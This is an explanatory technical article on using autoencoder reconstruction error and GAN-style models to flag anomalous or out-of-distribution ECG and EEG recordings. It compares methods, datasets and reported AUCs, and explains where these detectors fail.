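# Autoencoder reconstruction error as an out-of-distribution signal for ECG, EEG and other physiological recordings, and where it fails

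## What does reconstruction error measure, and what counts as out-of-distribution in an ECG or EEG?

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input to a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. To detect unusual medical signals, researchers train an autoencoder on ordinary recordings, run a new recording through it, and measure the difference between the rebuilt copy and the original, called the reconstruction error. A large error suggests that the recording does not resemble the training data, perhaps because the patient has a disease, an electrode has come loose, or the recording comes from a machine that the training data did not cover. The method appeals to medical researchers because it needs no examples of what it should detect. Hospitals hold few recordings of rare diseases, and nobody can list every way in which a signal goes wrong.

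### What the recordings contain

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as voltages between electrodes on the skin. Each voltage trace is called a lead. A standard hospital ECG has twelve leads, which record the same heartbeat from different directions, while a wearable patch often has only one.

A normal beat has a fixed sequence of shapes. The P wave, a low bump, comes from the activation of the atria, the heart's upper chambers. The QRS complex, a tall spike lasting about a tenth of a second, comes from the activation of the ventricles, the lower chambers that do most of the pumping. The ST segment, a nearly flat stretch, comes next, followed by the T wave, a broad bump that the ventricles produce as they recover electrically. Diseases alter different parts of this sequence. A conduction disturbance can widen the QRS complex. In atrial fibrillation, a disordered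 rhythm of the atria, the P wave disappears. A blocked coronary artery may shift the ST segment by only a tenth of a millivolt, while the QRS complex is around a millivolt tall. A medically serious change can therefore be small in voltage and add little to a score that sums voltage differences.

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages from the brain through electrodes on the scalp, usually some tens of microvolts. It is the standard clinical test for epilepsy (Obeid and Picone, 2016, *The Temple University Hospital EEG Data Corpus*). An EEG has no template that repeats every second or so, as the heartbeat does in an ECG. Its rhythms change with sleep, attention and age, so ordinary EEGs vary much more than ordinary ECGs. The event of interest is often a seizure, which is a temporary disturbance of the brain's electrical activity, or one of the brief spikes that neurologists look for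 between seizures.

### From a recording to a score

Michelucci (2022), in *An Introduction to Autoencoders*, writes the two halves of the network as functions. The encoder g turns a recording x of n numbers into a code of q numbers, and the decoder f turns that code into a reconstruction x̂ = f(g(x)), which also has n numbers. The space of possible codes is called the latent space. In most designs q is much smaller than n, and this limit is called the bottleneck. Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints*, resampled each ten-second ECG to 512 time steps, so a twelve-lead recording came to 6,144 numbers.

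The usual anomaly score is the mean squared error between the recording and its reconstruction:

s(x) = (1/n) × Σ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)², summed over j = 1, …, n

If a toy recording has the values 0, 1.0, 0 and −0.2, and its reconstruction has the values 0.1, 0.8, 0 and −0.1, the squared differences are 0.01, 0.04, 0 and 0.01, and the score is their mean, 0.06 / 4 = 0.015. Squaring means that one sample that is off by 1 mV adds as much to the score as a hundred samples that are off by 0.1 mV. Some papers use the mean absolute error instead, which doesn't square the differences. The score measures only the average mismatch in signal values, so no score means "abnormal" until it is compared with the scores of ordinary recordings.

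Training adjusts g and f to minimize the average of s over the training recordings. Without a constraint, the network could learn to copy any input, and s would be close to zero for everything. The bottleneck prevents this by forcing the network to exploit regularities in the training data, such as a QRS complex normally following a P wave. Michelucci shows the effect of bottleneck size with 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Codes of 64 numbers gave good copies and codes of 16 gave legible ones, but with codes of 8 some digits came back wrong, including a 4 rebuilt as a 9. A bottleneck that is too tight therefore raises the score of ordinary inputs.

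Using reconstruction error to detect anomalies assumes that a model trained on ordinary data reconstructs ordinary data better than anything else. In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) define a perfect detector as one that scores every anomaly higher than all normal data. Training lowers the error on ordinary recordings, but no term in the loss raises it on anything else. High error on anomalies is a hoped-for side effect of the bottleneck, and Bouman and Heskes construct anomalies that do not produce it.

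In easy cases, reconstruction error can pick out an out-of-distribution input. Michelucci trained an autoencoder on 60,000 digit images, then added one picture of a shoe to a test set of 10,000 digits. The shoe had the highest error, 0.062. The second-highest, 0.022, came from a badly written digit that could be a 4 or an unfinished 9. A shoe is much further from a digit than most diseased ECGs are from healthy ones, so we can infer little about medicine from this test. The digit is perhaps the more instructive image, because it was unusual but belonged to the right class.

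### Four things that papers call anomalous

A recording is in-distribution if it comes from the same kinds of patients, conditions and devices as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. The terms are relative to a training set, so the same ECG can be in-distribution for one model and OOD for another. Papers on physiological signals use "anomaly" for four different kinds of departure from the training data.

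"Out-of-distribution" can mean that a recording shows disease. The researcher trains the autoencoder on healthy recordings and counts every disease as an anomaly, however common or well understood.

A recording can also be out-of-distribution because it shows a disease absent from training. In this case, the in-distribution data include both healthy recordings and recordings of diseases that a diagnostic program can already identify. A classifier with a fixed list of diagnoses has no output for a disease outside the list, so a filter in front of it should stop such a recording before the classifier labels it. To test such a filter for ECGs, Ibrahim and colleagues withheld one broad disease group at a time, removing from training every record that carried its label, including records that also carried a familiar diagnosis. Similar waveforms may still remain in the training data, because hypertrophy,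 a thickening of the heart muscle, can change the ST segment and T wave even in records not labelled "ST/T change".

Noise is a separate case because it concerns the recording rather than the patient. The *MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database*, in the public archive PhysioNet, distinguishes slow baseline wander, electrical activity from muscles, and artifacts from moving electrodes. Electrode motion is the most troublesome because it can imitate ectopic beats (beats that start in the wrong part of the heart) and simple filters do not remove it. Obeid and Picone warn of a similar problem in EEG, where an eye movement can be mistaken for an epileptic spike. Noise also varies in degree, so someone must decide how much makes a recording unusable. In *Brno University of Technology ECG Quality Database (BUT QDB)*, Nemcova, Smisek and colleagues (2020) sorted ECG signals into class 1, with every wave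 clearly visible; class 2, with only the QRS complexes reliably detectable; and class 3, unfit for any analysis. Ibrahim and colleagues accepted classes 1 and 2 and called a ten-second window anomalous if at least one second of it fell in class 3.

The remaining departure is a new device or population. A clean recording from a healthy patient can still differ from the training data because the hospital uses different electrodes, or treats children where the training hospital treated adults. Obeid and Picone found that even within a single hospital, 87% of the EEG data was sampled at 250 Hz and the rest at 256, 400 or 512 Hz, and the number of EEG channels differed from file to file. They caution that an algorithm trained on 31 specific channels may fail when one of them is disconnected.

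These meanings conflict in practice. Someone who runs a screening programme wants an alarm for any disease, and would rather repeat a noisy recording than send it to a cardiologist. Someone who checks signal quality needs a detector that passes a clean recording of a very sick heart and rejects a recording of a healthy one made with a loose electrode. The filter of Ibrahim and colleagues has to pass known diseases and stop both noise and unknown diseases. It is less clear whether a new ECG machine should count as out-of-distribution. An alarm on every patient it records would be useless as a sign of illness, but would be a fair warning if the classifier behind the filter performs badly on that machine. Reconstruction error is a single number that does not show why it is high, so success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others.

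### What goes into the training set

Bouman and Heskes separate two settings. In the setting they call semi-supervised (older papers say "one-class classification"), the training set contains only normal data. In the unsupervised setting, the data form a single unlabelled pool, an unknown part of which is anomalous. Papers don't use these terms consistently. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, call their detectors unsupervised, although they used diagnostic labels to keep the withheld disease out of training.

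A network trained on a mixed pool also learns to lower its error on the anomalies in the pool. Michelucci therefore requires anomalies to be a negligible share of the training data, as in his example of credit card fraud, which makes up about 0.1% of transactions. Anomalies are far more common in hospital archives. *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2022) describes a collection in which 9,514 of 21,799 ECG records are labelled "normal ECG", leaving 56% without that label. Anyone who wants to use such an archive to detect disease must first select the healthy records, which a cardiologist must already have read. The method therefore still needs labels for the normal records, though not for the anomalies. A "normal" diagnosis also does not guarantee a clean signal, and PTB-XL lists noise and baseline drift in separate fields.

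### Sensitivity, false positives and AUC

To turn a score into an alarm, the user picks a threshold and flags every recording that scores above it. Suppose a test set holds 50 anomalies and 950 in-distribution recordings, and one choice of threshold gives these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalies | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| In-distribution recordings | 95 | 855 | 950 |

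Sensitivity is the share of anomalies that the detector flags, here 40 / 50 = 80%. The false positive rate is the share of in-distribution recordings that it flags, here 95 / 950 = 10%. Even so, only 40 of the 135 alarms are real, because in-distribution recordings outnumber anomalies by 19 to 1. Raising the threshold removes false alarms but also some true ones.

Many papers avoid the choice by reporting the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution recording. The test set above contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs, so an AUC of 0.90 would mean that the anomaly scores higher in 42,750 of them. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.0. Below 0.5, the anomalies tend to score lower than the ordinary data. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores,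 readers cannot tell from it whether a usable threshold exists or whether a threshold chosen on one group of patients works for another.

The autoencoder results of Ibrahim and colleagues show that an AUC means little unless the reader knows which anomaly was tested. The best configuration reached an AUC of 0.99 for severe noise. For diseases withheld from training, the best AUCs ranged from 0.78 for hypertrophy to 0.59 for myocardial infarction (heart attack). An AUC of 0.59 means that the diseased recording had the lower reconstruction error in about two out of five pairs of one diseased and one in-distribution recording. All these values are somewhat optimistic because Ibrahim and colleagues chose the configurations by their test results. The noise and disease tests also used different databases and numbers of leads, so the difference in AUC does not show exactly how much easier noise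 is to detect.

### The datasets that recur

Most of the evidence comes from seven public collections.

- MIT-BIH Arrhythmia: Moody and Mark (2005), in *MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database*, provide 48 half-hour, two-channel ECGs from 47 people with about 110,000 labelled beats; 25 of the records are there because they contain uncommon arrhythmias, so the mix is not that of a typical clinic.
- MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test: PhysioNet offers 12 half-hour ECGs, made by adding electrode-motion noise at six strengths to two clean MIT-BIH records, and three half-hour recordings of noise alone.
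- PTB-XL: Wagner and colleagues collected 21,799 ten-second, twelve-lead ECGs from 18,869 patients, with five overlapping diagnostic groups (normal, myocardial infarction, ST/T change, conduction disturbance, hypertrophy); older papers give 21,837 records because early releases contained duplicates.
- CPSC 2018: the China Physiological Signal Challenge released 6,877 twelve-lead ECGs, according to PhysioNet, and *Two-dimensional ECG-based cardiac arrhythmia classification using DSE-ResNet* describes them as coming from 11 hospitals, with one normal and eight abnormal classes.
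- BUT QDB: Nemcova and colleagues recorded 18 single-lead ECGs, each at least 24 hours long, from 15 people going about their daily lives, and had experts grade parts of them for signal quality.
- CHB-MIT: Guttag (2010), in *CHB-MIT Scalp EEG Database*, presents scalp EEG from 22 patients, mostly children, whose seizures had resisted treatment; with a case added later, the collection has 198 marked seizures.
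- Temple University EEG corpus: the current release holds 26,846 clinical recordings from 2002 to 2017, according to *Electroencephalography (EEG) Resources*, with separate labelled subsets for abnormal recordings, artifacts and seizures.

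## How do autoencoders and GAN-style models turn a recording into an anomaly score?

Before an autoencoder reconstructs a recording, software usually filters the trace, cuts it into pieces and rescales each piece. Any of these steps can remove the change that a doctor would look for, and no network can distinguish a diseased beat from a healthy one if these steps have made them identical.

### Filtering

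Filters remove frequencies that researchers regard as noise. In *Sparse Temporal AutoEncoder for ECG Anomaly Detection*, Daci, Taleb-Ahmed and colleagues (2026) suppressed frequencies below 1 Hz to remove baseline wander, used a narrow filter against mains interference, and then suppressed frequencies above 25 Hz.

Signs of disease overlap with noise in frequency, so a filter affects both. A shifted ST segment is a slow change, and a filter that removes baseline wander also removes part of the shift. *An Attention-Augmented VAE-BiLSTM Framework for Anomaly Detection in 12-Lead ECG Signals* (2025) compares traces before and after processing and shows that small ST deviations visible in the raw signal shrink in the processed one. The paper treats this as an acceptable tradeoff for a cleaner input but warns that the detector may miss more anomalies. At the high-frequency end, a 25 Hz limit reduces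 muscle noise but also rounds off the sharp edges of the QRS complex.

Daci and colleagues also dropped every recording that failed an automatic quality check, in both the training and test sets, so their results apply to fairly clean ECGs.

### Single beats or longer windows

Many ECG detectors process one heartbeat at a time. *BeatGAN* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses 320 samples around each R peak, the tip of the QRS complex, with 140 before it and 180 after. MIT-BIH recordings have 360 samples per second, so each segment lasts 0.89 seconds. *Abnormal ECG detection based on an adversarial autoencoder* (Shan, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses 250 samples, or 0.69 seconds. Because the R peak is always in the same position, ordinary beats look much alike, and a short code can describe them.

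Splitting a recording into single beats discards most of the information about rhythm, including the irregular spacing between beats in atrial fibrillation. BeatGAN's window starts 0.39 seconds before the R peak, so when a beat follows the previous one by only 0.6 seconds, the window still includes part of the previous T wave. Intervals that vary between 0.8 and 1.1 seconds barely change what the window contains.

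*ECG Latent Feature Extraction with Autoencoders for Downstream Prediction Tasks* (2025) goes further and reduces ten seconds of ECG to one representative beat of 0.75 seconds. It also converts the twelve leads into three computed directions. Together, these steps reduce 120,000 values to 2,250. The result summarizes a steady heartbeat efficiently but leaves out occasional abnormal beats.

Extracting individual beats also requires knowing where they are. Zhou, Shan and their colleagues took the R peaks from the database's expert annotations. A wearable monitor has to detect the peaks itself, and a misplaced window can raise the reconstruction error of a healthy beat.

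Longer windows keep the rhythm, so the network has to reproduce the timing of each beat as well as its shape. Daci and colleagues reconstructed whole ten-second recordings, and *FADE* (2025), which forecasts the next stretch of ECG instead of copying the input, uses four-second windows. The usual error measures penalize mistimed peaks heavily. If the input has a 1 mV spike at one sample, a copy with no spike has a squared error of 1 at that sample. A copy with the spike one sample late has an error of 1 at both the correct and the late position, so its total error is twice that of the copy with no spike.

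Liu, Zhou and colleagues tried to reduce the penalty for small timing differences in *Time Series Anomaly Detection With Adversarial Reconstruction Networks*, the longer journal version of the BeatGAN work. They replaced the squared error with soft dynamic time warping, a distance that lets one signal stretch or shrink slightly in time to match another. For single beats, the AUC fell from 0.945 to 0.922. The beats were already aligned on the R peak, so there was little mistiming to correct.

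### Scaling

Voltages depend on body build and electrode placement as well as on the heart, and networks train more steadily when all inputs have a similar range. Recordings are therefore often scaled with the min-max method, which maps the lowest value in each piece to −1 and the highest to 1. For example, a toy beat with the values 0, 1.0 and 0.3 mV and a weaker one with 0, 0.5 and 0.15 mV both become −1, 1 and −0.4. This removes the difference in voltage between them, though unusually low voltage can be a sign of fluid around the heart and unusually high voltage a sign of hypertrophy. Scaling each piece to mean zero and standard deviation one has the same effect.

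Scaling each lead of each recording separately, as Daci and colleagues did, also removes differences in size between leads. Artifacts distort the scaled signal further. If a loose electrode adds a 4 mV spike to a window with 1 mV QRS complexes, min-max scaling shrinks those healthy complexes to a quarter of their usual height.

The alternative is to normalize every recording with the same numbers. *Capturing Cardiac Cyclicity through Phase-Equivariant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) computes one mean and one standard deviation per lead from the training recordings and applies them to every ECG, which keeps differences in amplitude between recordings. *ECG Latent Feature Extraction with Autoencoders for Downstream Prediction Tasks* instead divides by the largest absolute voltage in the dataset. Its stated reason is that standardizing reduces differences between patients even when the mean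 and standard deviation are global. That objection doesn't hold, because a QRS complex half as tall as another stays half as tall when both signals have the same number subtracted and are divided by the same number. Dividing by the maximum also means that a single extreme artifact can set the scale for the whole dataset.

FADE normalizes the dataset of healthy rhythms but not the MIT-BIH arrhythmia recordings, to leave the abnormal signals intact. However, a model trained on one scale and tested on another may produce large errors for healthy and diseased beats alike.

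Even if preprocessing preserves amplitude, the anomaly score may not reflect it. Liu and colleagues trained versions of BeatGAN on sine waves with low or high amplitude and low or high frequency, then tested each version on all four combinations. The models reconstructed waves of unfamiliar amplitude well but made much larger errors on unfamiliar frequencies. An ECG is more complicated than a sine wave, but the result suggests that a normally shaped QRS complex of abnormal height could get a low score.

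### The encoder and decoder

The prepared signal then goes through the network. In a dense network, every unit in a layer has a separate weight for every input value, so the network has to learn a wave's shape separately at each position. A convolutional network slides short filters along the signal, so it can respond to the same shape wherever it occurs. A recurrent network processes the samples in order and carries a running summary from one to the next. For each moment, attention computes a weighted mixture of information from other moments, which makes it easier to relate beats several seconds apart.

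Convolutional layers seem to work better than recurrent ones for single heartbeats. On MIT-BIH, Liu and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.945 for BeatGAN with convolutional layers and 0.836 with recurrent ones. A plain recurrent autoencoder reached 0.596. The two versions of BeatGAN tied at about 0.82 on sensor data from a water-treatment plant, so convolution seems to suit the ECG in particular. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because convolution is good at learning local patterns, such as the P wave and the QRS complex.

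Shan and colleagues used a temporal convolutional network, whose filters skip samples. The gaps widen with each layer, so a few layers can cover a long stretch of signal. Their encoder shortens a beat from 250 time steps to 50, then 10, then 2, and ends with a code of 8 numbers. BeatGAN compresses 320 samples to 50 numbers, a much looser bottleneck.

### Squared or absolute error

The score depends on how the detector measures the difference between the recording and the network's reconstruction. Two invented beats, each with eight samples in millivolts, illustrate this. Beat A is healthy but has a taller R peak than the network can reproduce. Beat B has a raised ST segment and T wave, which the network replaces with a normal shape.

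| | P | flat | R | S | ST | ST | T | flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat A | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Copy of A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Absolute error | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Beat B | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Copy of B | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Absolute error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

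For beat A, the mean squared error (MSE) is 0.4² / 8 = 0.020 and the mean absolute error (MAE) is 0.4 / 8 = 0.050. For beat B, the MSE is 3 × 0.2² / 8 = 0.015 and the MAE is 3 × 0.2 / 8 = 0.075. The healthy beat (A) is therefore more anomalous than the diseased beat (B) by MSE, but less anomalous by MAE.

MSE gives more weight to errors concentrated in a few samples than to the same total error spread over many. In an ECG, these concentrated errors tend to fall on the QRS complex, where the voltage is high and changes fast. If the reconstruction of a 1 mV R peak is 30% too low, that one sample adds as much to the MSE as nine samples of a completely missing 0.1 mV P wave. Under MAE it adds as much as three, so MAE reduces the bias towards the QRS complex but doesn't remove it.

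The loss used to train the network can differ from the score used to flag a recording. *Pathology-Aware Multi-View Contrastive Learning for Patient-Independent ECG Reconstruction* (2026), which reconstructs missing leads, trains its decoder on a combination of mean squared error, to react to large deviations, and mean absolute error, to keep outliers from dominating. In *Adversarial Anomaly Detection using Gaussian Priors and Nonlinear Anomaly Scores*, Lüer, Weber and colleagues (2023) found that their plain autoencoder worked best when trained with cross-entropy, a loss more common in classification.

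### Pooling errors into one number

The network produces an error for every sample of every lead, and most detectors average these errors, which dilutes brief events. Suppose the usual squared error is 1 unit and a ten-second recording contains one abnormal beat that lasts 0.8 seconds and has an error of 5 units. The average rises to 1.32 if the abnormality appears in all twelve leads, but only to 1.05 if it appears in two. An increase that small is easily lost among the ordinary differences between healthy people.

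Taking the largest error instead of the average would keep the full 5 units in both cases, but a knock on one electrode would then be enough to raise an alarm. Cutting the signal into beats and scoring each one separately avoids much of the dilution over time. For four-channel body-motion data, Zhou and colleagues compromised by taking the largest error across the channels at each moment, to show where in the recording the anomaly was.

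Daci and colleagues changed the weights in the average. Their decoder outputs a reconstruction x̂ and, for each time point, a second number, here called u, that represents how uncertain the reconstruction is. Training minimizes

exp(−u) × (x̂ − x)² + u

averaged over the recording. A large u shrinks the first term but adds to the second. If the typical squared error at some point is e, the sum is smallest when u = ln e, and exp(−u) is then 1/e. The anomaly score keeps only the first term, so in effect it divides each squared error by the error that the network expects at that point.

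This can reverse the ranking of the two toy beats. If the expected squared error is 0.04 at the R peak, where small mistakes are normal, and 0.0025 on the ST segment and T wave, beat A scores (0.16 / 0.04) / 8 = 0.5 and beat B scores 3 × (0.04 / 0.0025) / 8 = 6.

The scheme may score strange-looking segments too low. The network computes u from the recording under test, and the score leaves out the penalty for a large u, so a segment's score goes down if the network predicts a large error there. Daci and colleagues tested variants of other parts of the model but report no version without the weights, so it isn't clear how much the weights contribute.

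The sparse temporal autoencoder by Daci and colleagues has two encoders, one for the waveform and one for a spectrogram, which maps how strongly each frequency is present at each moment. Attention combines the encoders' outputs, using only selected time steps within blocks to save computation. Training hides random patches of the input. They trained the model on 8,167 normal PTB-XL recordings and tested it on 912 normal and 1,248 abnormal ones. It reached an AUC of 0.872, against 0.781 without the spectrogram. The decoder rebuilds only the waveform, so the score includes no spectral error. The spectrogram must help by giving the network information that makes normal signals easier to restore than abnormal ones.

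Daci and colleagues' model beat its three closest competitors, which all had an AUC of 0.860, by 0.012. That lead is small for a test set of this size, and they don't report the spread over repeated training runs. The model's AUC was 0.849 when ordinary attention replaced their restricted version.

### The variational autoencoder

A plain autoencoder may scatter its codes anywhere in the latent space. The variational autoencoder (VAE), from *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), keeps them in a known region. Its encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the code. The network draws a random code z from that distribution, and the decoder reconstructs the recording from z. Lüer and colleagues write the training objective with a weight β:

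loss = −log p(x | z) + β × KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is the reconstruction term. It is large when the decoder considers the actual recording x improbable given the code, and if the decoder assumes normally distributed errors of fixed size, it amounts to the squared error times a constant, plus another constant. In the second term, q(z | x) is the distribution that the encoder outputs and p(z) is the prior, usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the first departs from the second. For one number in the code it is

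½ × (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

which is 0 when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and about 2.3 when μ = 2 and σ = 0.5. The original VAE has β = 1.

The anomaly score is usually the reconstruction error alone. Zhou and colleagues describe the VAE's KL term as regularizing training but not contributing to the score. Because the VAE samples its code at random, the same ECG can get slightly different scores on two runs unless the detector uses the mean μ or averages several draws.

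Some detectors also include the latent code in the anomaly score. Lüer and colleagues added a term based on the code's distance from the centre of the latent space. For a code of k independent standard normal numbers, the most common distance is √(k − 1), or about 2.2 for the six numbers in their model, so a much larger or smaller distance is suspicious. The extra term usually made little difference.

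The KL term penalizes precise codes, so reconstructions of ordinary beats become blurrier and their errors rise. In the MIT-BIH comparison by Zhou and colleagues, the VAE had an AUC of 0.832, against 0.894 for a plain autoencoder. Lüer and colleagues searched over values of β for their VAE baseline and got the best results with β = 0, which removes the KL term. With a very large β, the codes in their own model matched the prior almost perfectly, but the generated beats lost the variety of real ones.

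### Searching for the nearest normal signal: AnoGAN and f-AnoGAN

A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce artificial signals that resemble its training data. It has a generator G, which turns a random code z into a signal, and a discriminator D, which outputs the probability that a signal is real. Training adjusts D to increase

log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(z)))

averaged over real signals x and random codes z, and adjusts G to decrease it. If all goes well, the generator ends up producing signals that the discriminator can't tell from real ones.

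A GAN trained on healthy recordings can generate healthy-looking signals, but it has no encoder, so it offers no direct way to copy a given recording. AnoGAN, which Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery*, developed for retinal scans, gets round this with a search:

1. Train the GAN on normal data and then freeze it.
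2. For a new input x, start from a random code z and generate G(z).
3. Measure the mismatch between x and G(z), both in the signals themselves and in the discriminator's internal features.
4. Change z slightly in the direction that reduces the mismatch, and repeat, 500 times in the original work.
5. Use the mismatch that remains as the anomaly score.

The score is (1 − λ) × R + λ × F, where λ is 0.1. R is the difference between x and G(z), and F is the difference between h(x) and h(G(z)), where h(x) is the discriminator's internal features for x. These features come from a layer before the final real-or-artificial output, so F compares patterns in the two signals rather than two probabilities.

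Suppose a toy generator G can only produce scaled copies of one healthy beat, G(z) = z × (0.1, 1.0, 0.3), and the input is (0, 0.8, 0.6), where the third value is a T wave that is far too tall. The search finds the scale that minimizes the squared error, z = 0.89, which gives a generated beat of about (0.09, 0.89, 0.27). The remaining errors are 0.09, 0.09 and 0.33, so most of the mismatch is on the abnormal T wave. Some of it spreads to the other two samples because the search raises the scale to fit the tall T wave more closely.

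With a real generator, the search is slow and can stop at a code that is better than its neighbours but far from the best. A healthy beat then gets a high score because the search failed. Lüer and colleagues note that starting the search from several points reduces this error somewhat. Zhou and colleagues found that AnoGAN took about 1,400 times as long to run as BeatGAN, which works out to about 3.7 seconds per heartbeat. A resting heart beats about once a second, so AnoGAN would fall steadily behind a live recording.

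Schlegl and colleagues (2019), in *f-AnoGAN*, replaced the search with an encoder. They first train a Wasserstein GAN, a variant that is easier to train, on normal data. They then freeze it and train an encoder E to find a suitable code in a single step. *AutoQC-Bench*, a microscopy benchmark that includes f-AnoGAN, gives the encoder's loss as

(1/n) × ‖x − G(E(x))‖² + (κ/m) × ‖h(x) − h(G(E(x)))‖²

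where n is the number of values in the input, m is the number of features and κ is a weight. These are the two mismatches from AnoGAN in squared form, but the encoder learns to reduce them for all the training data at once, so a new input needs no search. *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods*, a review of work on retinal disease, credits the change with making real-time detection feasible.

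Both models come from imaging, but AnoGAN has had some use on ECGs. *Generative Adversarial Networks for Modeling Bio-Electric Fields in Medicine* reports that Shin and colleagues adjusted the balance between AnoGAN's losses and reached an AUC of 0.9475. The same review describes MadeGAN, which adds a memory of normal patterns.

### BeatGAN and adversarial autoencoders

An adversarial autoencoder trains the encoder, the decoder and the discriminator together. The decoder serves as the generator, but it takes codes from real recordings rather than random ones. BeatGAN is the best-known example for ECGs.

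BeatGAN's encoder has five convolutional layers and reduces a beat of 320 samples to 50 numbers. The decoder mirrors it, and the discriminator has the same design as the encoder. In each round of training, the model reconstructs a batch of normal beats. The discriminator then learns to label the originals 1 and the reconstructions 0, after which the encoder and decoder learn to reduce

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × ‖h(x) − h(x̂)‖²

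where h again stands for the discriminator's internal features and λ is 1. The second part is the feature-matching loss. Zhou and colleagues use it because training directly on the discriminator's verdict worked badly: the training signal faded, and the decoder tended to produce too few kinds of beat. Feature matching compares each original with its own reconstruction, so the decoder can't satisfy it with some other realistic beat.

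Healthy beats vary slightly in speed. To help the model tolerate this, Zhou and colleagues made extra training beats by deleting 16 randomly chosen samples and inserting 16 others, each the average of its two neighbours. For example, a five-sample beat (0, 0.2, 1.0, 0.3, 0) might lose its 0.2 and gain a value between 0.3 and 0, becoming (0, 1.0, 0.3, 0.15, 0). This shortens some parts of the beat and lengthens others while keeping its total length the same. Training on these extra beats raised the AUC from 0.945 to 0.948, a gain smaller than the spread between test folds.

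At test time, BeatGAN reconstructs each beat once, without using the discriminator, and takes the squared error as the anomaly score. This takes 2.6 milliseconds per beat on a graphics processor. The error at each sample also shows where the beat differs from its reconstruction. Zhou and colleagues show a ventricular escape beat (a late beat that starts in the ventricles) in which the largest errors fall on the QRS complex, the abnormal part. They chose this example and don't measure how often the largest errors fall on the abnormal part of a beat. The journal version adds an alarm threshold based on extreme value theory.

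ECG-AAE, a model by Shan and colleagues, has the same three parts. Its score formula combines reconstruction error with the discriminator's output, but they set the output's weight to zero, so the discriminator is again used only during training. On MIT-BIH the model flagged 4,930 of 5,000 abnormal beats and 257 of 5,000 normal ones. On a hospital dataset in which every beat came from a different person, it flagged 4,917 abnormal beats and 559 normal ones, so the false positive rate rose from 5% to 11%. Shan and colleagues attribute the difference to MIT-BIH's small number of patients, whose beats resemble one another. They chose the training and test beats at random, so both sets probably include beats from the same people.

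### Does adversarial training improve detection?

Three comparisons on MIT-BIH give different answers. The figures are AUCs.

| Model | Zhou and colleagues | Lüer and colleagues | Shan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 0.792 | – | 0.837 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.816 | – | – |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.894 | 0.900 | 0.923 |
| VAE | 0.832 | 0.883 | 0.801 |
| AnoGAN | 0.864 | – | 0.928 |
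| GANomaly | 0.908 | – | – |
| BeatGAN | 0.945 | 0.862 | – |
| BeatGAN, modified | – | 0.897 | – |
| β-VAEGAN | – | 0.918 | – |
| ECG-AAE | – | – | 0.967 |

The first two rows are older methods. A one-class SVM draws a boundary around the normal data, and principal component analysis reconstructs a beat from a weighted sum of fixed shapes. GANomaly encodes the input, reconstructs it, then encodes the reconstruction and compares the two codes. β-VAEGAN, designed by Lüer and colleagues, is a VAE with a discriminator.

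Each group's own model ranks first in its own column. In the rerun by Lüer and colleagues, BeatGAN scored below the plain autoencoder, even though they had helped it by combining its errors with a classifier trained on labelled anomalies. They attribute this to BeatGAN's 50-number code, which is large enough that the model has little need to compress the 160 samples per beat in their version of the data. Reducing the code to six numbers, along with changes to the discriminator and the training, raised BeatGAN to 0.897, about level with the plain autoencoder's 0.900. The plain autoencoder also had a six-number code, so much of BeatGAN's apparent weakness may have come from the size of its code.

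Comparisons between columns are even riskier because the groups disagree about which beats are abnormal. Zhou and colleagues followed a standard that counts bundle branch block, a conduction disturbance, as normal, while Shan and colleagues counted it as an anomaly. MIT-BIH has more than 15,000 such beats. The AUCs in the last column are also suspect. For all fourteen methods that Shan and colleagues tested on MIT-BIH, the AUC is within half a percentage point of the accuracy. Computing the AUC from final yes-or-no flags instead of from the scores would produce this match on a test set with equal numbers of normal and abnormal beats. If the AUCs were computed that way, the ranking in that column may depend partly on each method's threshold.

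Changing the dataset makes a larger difference than most changes of model. Daci and colleagues list BeatGAN at 0.799 on PTB-XL, where the anomalies include many kinds of heart disease rather than individual abnormal beats.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect only modest gains. The discriminator pushes reconstructions of normal beats to look like normal beats, which can sharpen them and lower the scores of healthy recordings. But, as with a plain autoencoder, the loss does not penalize a good reconstruction of an abnormal beat. The encoder may give an abnormal beat a code unlike any that occurred in training, and the discriminator was never applied to the decoder's output for such a code. Lüer and colleagues examined randomly selected reconstructions and found that their model still reproduced some abnormal beats closely.

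Liu and colleagues tested USAD, another detector built from adversarially trained autoencoders, and got an AUC of 0.352 on MIT-BIH, which means it gave normal examples higher anomaly scores than abnormal ones more often than not. USAD comes from work on general time series, and better tuning might have helped, but the discriminating part of its training did not prevent this reversal. In the original AnoGAN experiments on retinal scans, an adversarially trained autoencoder reached an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.89 for AnoGAN, because it adapted too well to the anomalies.

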